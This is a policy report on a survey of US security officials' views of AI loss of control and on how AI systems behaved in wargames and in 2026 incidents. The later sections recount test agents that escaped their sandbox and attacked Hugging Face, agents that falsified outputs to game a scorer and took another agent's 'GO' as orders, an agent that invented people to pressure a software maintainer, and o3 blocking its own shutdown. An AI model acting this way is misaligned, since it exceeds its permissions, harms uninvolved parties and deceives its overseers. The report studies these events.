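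IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked respondents to suggest other people, so the sample was well informed but not representative. Of the respondents, 93 per cent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent worked on AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Officials who never think about AI were unlikely to be invited and had less reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering more than 70 questions, even for $150.

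If 26 per cent of the 111 respondents, or about 29 people, hold some view, the true figure for all 350 people invited could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if no non-respondents share it, to 77 per cent, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where between them the true figure lies. A larger sample from the same networks would have much the same bias, although IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan present the sample size as a protection against bias in their foreword.

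The Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, supported the AI Risk Barometer. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* shows that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) planned from the start for the survey to cover a catastrophic loss of control and policymakers' "risk appetites". IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and there is no sign that anyone altered the answers. A funder's interests can still affect which questions researchers ask and who agrees to answer them.

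### How likely they think loss of control is

The median estimate of the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. However, the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, with clusters towards both ends, so the median falls between two groups and does not represent a shared view.

Some of this disagreement may come from the wording. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the question was about AI that operates "outside human control", while the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it". Without that addition, the question could cover an agent that briefly escapes, as some did in the incidents disclosed that summer. With it, the question describes what Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control. A person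 could reasonably give a high number for the first version and a low one for the second.

Respondents' answers about catastrophe suggest that many had something milder in mind. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more and 40 per cent put it at 5 per cent or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Consider someone who gives 33 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for catastrophe. Even if every catastrophe they imagine follows from that loss of control, the chance that losing control leads to one is only

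0.05 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 15%

A respondent might think people would probably avoid a catastrophe after losing control of AI, at least until 2050. This view is more plausible if the loss of control is temporary than if it is permanent. The published results don't pair each respondent's two answers, so they don't show how many held this view.

IST has sometimes overstated or garbled the result. Its press release says 33 per cent of respondents expected AI to escape human control, but 33 per cent was the median estimate of the probability that it would. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili told the launch event respondents were "very confident" it would happen, though the median respondent thought it was about twice as likely not to.

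The respondents also found forecasting difficult. IST asked for an early date, a best guess and a late date for the arrival of AGI and of superintelligence, and 17 people gave dates in an impossible order. Two more had simply reversed them. The analysts kept the best guesses from those 17 people and discarded their other dates. Such mistakes are common when people express uncertainty in numbers, but they are a reason not to give much weight to the difference between 30 and 35 per cent, for example.

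Respondents split evenly on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. IST's own six-level warning scale is useful only if such signs appear. In an optional section on cybersecurity, 42 people said how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 48 per cent said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

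### Estimated and acceptable risk

IST wanted to find a "Compton Constant" for AI, named after Arthur Compton's dilemma before the first atomic test. Respondents chose a range for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe and another for the risk society should accept to gain the benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, while 26 per cent set it at 5 per cent or more, including 12 per cent who would accept a risk of at least 20 per cent. Twenty-four per cent were too uncertain to name a limit.

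Only 56 people, about half the sample, gave concrete answers to both questions. The numbers of people below follow from the published percentages.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The first two rows add up to IST's headline figure of 61 per cent "at or above" the limit. A chart title in the appendix misstates this as "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold", and two other passages make the same mistake. The figure for "above" is 45 per cent, which is not a majority. The nine people in the middle row may have put the risk above or below their limit. For example, someone who chose 1 to 5 per cent for both might have had in mind a risk of 2 per cent and a limit of 4.

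The comparison is also weaker evidence about loss of control than IST implies. The question covered catastrophes from any use of AI, though Tkeshelashvili described the result at the launch as being about losing control. A respondent who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could put the risk above their own limit while seeing AI purely as a tool.

A respondent whose risk estimate exceeds the limit does not necessarily want the United States to stop. As in the section on racing, that decision depends on how much US restraint would reduce the risk if China carried on, but IST asked only for the total risk.

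Still, these limits are low compared with the worked example in the section on racing, where restraint carried no risk and racing became the worse choice at a risk of about 24 per cent. That threshold falls to 1 per cent only if catastrophe is valued at about −15, on a scale where winning is worth 1 and a rival's victory 0.2. Officials who set such a low limit either think mass death is far worse than losing the race, which is a common moral view, or did not consider what they would have to give up to stay within it.

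### AI as "a tool to acquire"

The respondents' ranking of threats is the best evidence of how they model AI. Each chose three, and 72 per cent included adversarial misuse, such as biological or cyber weapons made with AI's help. Automated disinformation came next with 51 per cent. Security weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third at 39 per cent. None of these four threats requires a system with aims of its own. The first two fit the tool model, weak security is a fault in equipment, and ceding agency, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes it, means people giving control away.

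This ranking is consistent with the 33 per cent estimate. An official can think loss of control fairly likely and still rank misuse higher, because hostile states already use AI. But the ranking suggests that most of these officials would put additional money into defending against people who misuse AI.

The faulty-tool model was more prominent in answers about particular uses. Of the 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons, 62 per cent put wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks. The same share chose automation bias (trusting a machine's advice too readily) under time pressure. The outcome they feared most was accidental nuclear war. Across the whole sample, the top military concern was AI speeding up decisions until human commanders could not keep up.

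One respondent, asked about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding, wrote that "AI is framed as a tool to acquire rather than as a strategic environment". Reiner and Shanahan featured this idea prominently in their foreword, though it appeared in only some of the written answers. This criticism of the tool model does not lead to the agent model, because an environment can change how states deter and fight each other without having goals. A defence minister who accepted the criticism would reorganise the armed forces around AI but might never ask whether the systems could resist correction.

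A smaller group came closer to treating AI as an agent and worried about systems with misaligned objectives. Others feared that oversight would erode without anyone noticing. One was concerned about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated" and which human skills had been lost. Several pointed out that the government has no process for deciding what to do when a warning sign appears. IST's warning scale does not include one either.

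A vocal minority of respondents rejected AGI and superintelligence as a basis for policy. They argued that companies define the terms to attract investment, and that the armed forces can improve their capabilities without deciding whether AGI is likely. The first argument has some merit, since Congress told the Pentagon to plan for AGI without defining it. But an agent could escape its operators without being an AGI, so dropping the term doesn't settle whether people can control AI. One respondent who thought the gains from AI were overestimated also thought its risks were "vastly" underestimated.

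### Speed, safety and limits on use

Asked to choose between faster AI development and more safety, the respondents divided almost evenly.

| Preference | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |
| Lean towards speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean towards safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the responses as slightly skewed towards caution, which is fair, but the skew depends on very few people. Safety was favoured to some degree by 32 per cent of respondents and speed by 29 per cent, a difference of about three people. The gap is clearer at the extremes, where six times as many respondents strongly favoured safety as strongly favoured speed. Hegseth's January 2026 memo ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", which would place it with the 29 per cent who favoured speed.

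Sixty-one per cent put the risk at or above their own limit and only 32 per cent favoured safety, but these percentages have different denominators. The 61 per cent is 34 people, or 31 per cent of the whole sample, so they could be nearly the same people who favoured safety. IST has invited other researchers to analyse its data, and comparing each person's two answers would be a good first step.

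The officials were more decisive about what kind of AI to build. Only 10 per cent would give priority to systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which leading AI companies are competing to build. General-purpose systems with little autonomy and narrow systems with high autonomy were each preferred by 28 per cent, and 22 per cent preferred narrow systems with little autonomy. However, respondents were stating preferences and did not have to say whether they would keep them if China built general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

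They also supported limits on military use of AI. Nearly all (96 per cent) said people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70 per cent opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Smaller majorities would forbid lethal autonomy without human authorisation (56 per cent) and the use of AI in mass surveillance (52 per cent). These last two resemble the limits Anthropic refused to drop in its dispute with the Pentagon. All four limits restrict what commanders may delegate to AI, so they would do little against a system that acted without permission.

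Respondents had more confidence in testing than in any other way to prevent a catastrophe. The report gives the share who rated it effective as 79 per cent in one place and 74 per cent in another. But many also said the government couldn't test AI systems independently and had to rely on the companies that sell them. Sixty-one per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, but only 44 per cent thought international coordination would be effective against catastrophic risk.

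More than half of the respondents who described AI's greatest promise for humanity mentioned health, including cures for most diseases. If AI can deliver these benefits, delay will mean more deaths, which is a reason for speed unrelated to defeating China. On security, many respondents thought the best opportunity was preventing a war, for example through earlier warning and agreed limits, while a vocal minority insisted that the real advantage was American primacy.

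### Other surveys of officers and experts

Some of the other surveys described here show how military people think about AI, though none asks officials for a probability of losing control. Research on automation bias compared the answers of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with those of members of the public. Defense One (2026) reports that about twice as many cadets as civilians worried about AI's dangerous consequences. Yet 79.5 per cent of cadets called AI exciting, compared with 61.6 per cent of the public, and cadets were much less likely to call it "sinister".

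One would expect that combination from people who model AI as a faulty tool. Soldiers handle explosives and aircraft that can kill them, and they learn to respect the danger without suspecting the equipment of bad intentions. But "sinister" can also mean unsettling, so the cadets' answers are only weak evidence of how they model AI. Cadets also have little experience of command and may change their minds as they gain it.

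In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, on what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. An officer could distrust an AI system because it makes mistakes or because it might work against its users, and only the second reason belongs to the agent model.

Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in both 2023 and 2025 about whether they found AI in warfare ethically acceptable. Repeating the American survey would be valuable too, because IST stopped collecting answers just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and only a second round could show whether officials have changed their minds. Tkeshelashvili has said she is sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers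 on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes a meeting at which experts discussed the findings and what to do next, which can help to interpret the existing answers.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed a larger group of 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that more than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented and only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions would keep up with the technology. Three-quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments. The experts worried that power would move from states to AI companies, and the main takeaways include no estimate of the chance that it moves to AI systems themselves.

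More than 70 per cent of the officials thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Governments have often improved safety after accidents, as in aviation, but this works only if people can recover from each one.

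## How AI systems have behaved in simulated crises and real incidents

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, the day after the Institute for Security and Technology stopped collecting officials' answers. OpenAI soon traced the break-in to AI agents it was testing. This incident and several others that summer are direct evidence of what AI systems do when they can reach real computers. An older kind of evidence comes from experiments in which language models play governments in an invented crisis.

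### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models in games where one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns. The researchers scored how severe the model's actions were. All five models tended to escalate, often through arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

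*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts who had played the same two-move wargame about a US–China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or only asked for the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.

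*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the affected side knew it was an accident.

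| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing, at least | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons, at least | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack, at least | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule raised choices that were already extreme. (Three of Payne's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices, which contradicts the main text.)

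No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender hard for the models to select, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game itself may also have discouraged concessions, since most games ended in a knockout and a player has little reason to concede when the other side can win outright.

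The models also misled each other. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

### Why a tendency to escalate is not an aim

These results are alarming, but they don't show that the models had aims of their own. Payne gave each model a country to lead and a crisis to win, and a model that threatens a nuclear strike in that role is pursuing the goal he set. The models deceived their opponents, which the rules allowed, but they didn't deceive Payne. Stronger evidence for the view of AI as an agent would be behavior such as tampering with the rules or trying to stop Payne from ending the game. The games couldn't test for this because the players had no overseer to obey or resist.

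GPT-5.2 shows how much behaviour can change while the goal stays the same. In games without a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons once in six games and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games against other models. Suppose victory is worth 1 and defeat 0. A nuclear strike brings victory with probability w and otherwise a disaster worth −K, and a player who waits still has a chance v of winning. Striking is the better choice when

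w − (1 − w)K > v

If w and K are both 0.5, the left side is 0.25. A player with a 40 per cent chance of winning later (v = 0.4) should wait, because 0.25 is less than 0.4. On the last turn, a losing player has no later chance to win, so v is zero and the same player should strike. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

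Simple corrections also reduce the tendency to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rerunning an earlier wargame with two non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation, as one would expect of a tool with a bad default setting.

Under the faulty-tool model, Payne's results are still a serious warning to armed forces that ask language models for advice. An officer could test GPT-5.2 in several slow crises, find it cautious, and then rely on it in a crisis with an ultimatum. The other models in the game made a similar mistake. Gemini, for example, cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Payne calls Claude "a calculating hawk" and Gemini "the madman", but a dozen or so games are weak evidence of character, and such labels make it easy to read motives into patterns of play.

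### AI agents on real computers

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead set up an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems to look for ways to pass the test. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

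OpenAI let two research groups that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, examine about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, shared discoveries and tried to make their cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked.

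One agent described the activity in its reasoning as infrastructure hacking and declined to join. Another recognised that it probably had no permission and paused, but then continued because a third agent had posted "GO". It treated the message as authorisation, although the agent that posted it had no authority to give orders. This is the kind of behaviour at issue in the White House's instruction to the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command.

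On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

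Anthropic searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company missed one of these, from January, in its first scan. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave a model no chance to reach an outside system, so the low rate may understate how often models gain unauthorised access when they can.

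| Who ran the tests | Scale | Did the testers intend internet access? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 agents joined the attack | No; the agents got around the restrictions |
| AISI | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Yes, but not for attacks on real people |
| Anthropic and an outside partner | Four incidents | No; a faulty set-up left the connection open |

Only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to reach the internet. AISI points out that its agents never tried to escape the isolated computers they ran on. Anthropic's partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, so Claude had reason to think its targets were imaginary.

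Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21 per cent of the 43 in which AISI tested it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 runs, and the remaining five models accounted for none in 44. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

### Badly designed tests, or goals pursued too far

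One explanation is poor test design. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's runs contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. OpenAI and AISI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

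Leah Siskind, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) that companies talk about AI escaping control to avoid responsibility for human decisions. Somebody lowered the safety limits, designed the test environment and gave the agents the software they used to reach the internet. In her view, each of these was a human decision that others could have reviewed.

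The other explanation is that the models pursued a goal past limits they could recognise. Some of AISI's agents did this even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Most of OpenAI's agents had already obtained the right code by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. The scorer did not check this, so the rest of the attack gained them nothing. An impossible task explains why an agent looks for a way around the rules, but not why it attacks an uninvolved company when it already has the answer.

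AISI tried to separate the two explanations by recreating its incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 had often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the test. If it believed this, its conduct would be less worrying, because it would not have expected to harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model gave invalid reasons for this conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

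This is the best evidence that bad test design was not the whole cause, but it isn't conclusive. The recreated targets were simulated, and a model's answer to a direct question may not match whatever drives its actions. The finding is a concern for armed forces because military exercises imitate real operations as closely as possible, so an agent that too readily concludes it is in an exercise could make the same mistake in a war.

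AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. By that standard the models were misaligned, whatever they believed. Their behavior still fell short of the full agent model, because most of the agents were trying to get a good score on a test that people had set. The exceptions were some OpenAI agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group, a goal no operator had chosen.

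There is less evidence in these incidents of AI systems resisting correction. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board within days of the company clearing the old one, but they seem to have treated its loss as an obstacle to passing the test. The evidence that AI systems resist shutdown comes mainly from artificial experiments. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations lists several in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, including one in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block its own shutdown.

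The faulty-tool model fits the incidents no better, because its main safeguard, human supervision, did not work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to agents using a message board and decided they didn't need to stop the test. Another OpenAI team had seen signs of the same behaviour in late May. OpenAI also had a better monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company says that system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

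Some agents also worked on falsifying the records that supervisors rely on. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained false outputs that agents had created on purpose. All the examples the investigators saw were obvious trials, and they found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans; the usual target was the automatic scorer. But a falsified record will mislead an investigator who reads it later, even if it was meant for the scorer.

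### How far to trust the companies' accounts

OpenAI supplied the data for both investigations of its incident. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with the company ruled out questions about its safeguards and the extent of the damage. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argues that nobody should call the work independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access. Another critic, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning and treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The METR and Redwood report quotes that reasoning, and it doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of the main cause, which was cheating on a test.

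Outsiders confirmed important parts of the story. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to it, and GitHub, which hosted the software project in AISI's case, confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service. This makes it unlikely that the story was a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, as Pinsent Masons reports some commentators suspected.

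### The school at Minab

Two military cases from 2026 involve a more familiar kind of failure. No one alleges that an AI system exceeded its instructions in either case.

During the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February, a strike hit a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that the strike killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Military Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates for Minab came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets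 as a school.

If these accounts are right, the AI may have worked as its makers intended but been given bad data. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who co-wrote the foreword to the survey of officials, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

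The pace of the campaign made verification harder. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed an hour to check each target, the command would need about 42 analysts working around the clock. If 1 per cent of the entries in a database were out of date and nobody checked them, ten of the thousand strikes would hit the wrong thing. The hour and the 1 per cent are only illustrations, but they show why a system that finds targets quickly gives people more checking to do, unless commanders decide to skip it.

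The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, and it had not said whether a person had verified the target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that they recognised the likely cause at once, but they had no inside knowledge of the strike.

Anthropic's role is also unclear. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces used the company's AI in the campaign just after the president ordered the government to stop using it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike. If a person selected each target, Directive 3000.09 would not have required senior officials to review the system.

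### The Chinese ship

The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) brought the second case to a wide audience. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship by force. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a description of the report as "entirely false".

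The many versions of the story all trace back to one CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which was published on 18 September and based on four anonymous sources. Biddle, the Jerusalem Post and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) all relied on it. Two weeks later, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the incident as not independently verified, and its headline wrongly dated the incident to September instead of the spring.

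The accounts differ on what the AI did. In Biddle's, the model generated the false report, so it invented or garbled a fact. According to The Straits Times, the analyst misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with AI's help, so the AI may only have made a human error more persuasive. In both accounts, other people passed the report on and began planning an operation before anyone found the mistake.

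"Almost started a war" also overstates the evidence. American forces came close to boarding a ship, and nobody can know whether China would have responded with a protest, a seizure of its own or something worse. Still, boarding a nuclear power's ship on false grounds carries a serious risk and no benefit.

Biddle mainly argues that the public worries about rogue AI while the Pentagon creates a more immediate danger with AI under human supervision. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in the Guardian. They are right that neither Minab nor the ship incident required a machine with aims of its own, and that at least one of these failures killed people, while the summer's agents killed no one. The ship incident shows that the faulty-tool model describes a real danger, but it can't show that the danger in the agent model is imaginary. Biddle's comparison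 of the escaped agents to a guided missile that veers off course also leaves out the agents' attempts to hide what they had done.

In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, players feared they would wrongly blame China for a rogue AI's attack. The ship incident suggests that an ordinary chatbot could lead to the same confrontation with China without any attack.

### What governments changed

The clearest official change is in how AISI runs its own tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the improvements: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how staff design the tests. In adopting these measures, AISI assumes that a model may try to exceed its instructions, so its working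 rules now treat AI as an agent.

Other British reactions have been less concrete. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. The prime minister's proposed "Manchester Compact" followed in November, though the letter behind it was mainly about self-improving AI.

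AISI's access to new models also became less certain. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test forthcoming models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. But by the end of November, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

In the United States, members of Congress responded with bills. A July bill would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing the development of advanced AI. The White House worked privately with AI companies on safety measures in August, and in September it agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. The timing suggests that the break-ins had some influence, but the published accounts don't establish this.

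American defence policy shows less sign of a response. Hegseth's January memo, NSPM-11 and the Senate committee's proposal for a repository of AI failures and near misses all predate the summer's incidents. A classified order or the revision of Directive 3000.09 that the White House requested in June could have changed policy since then.

OpenAI slowed down more than any of these governments. Unlike the teams in Intelligence Rising, it delayed training for the sake of safety, but only after its agents had broken into another company. It paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to safety work. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind.
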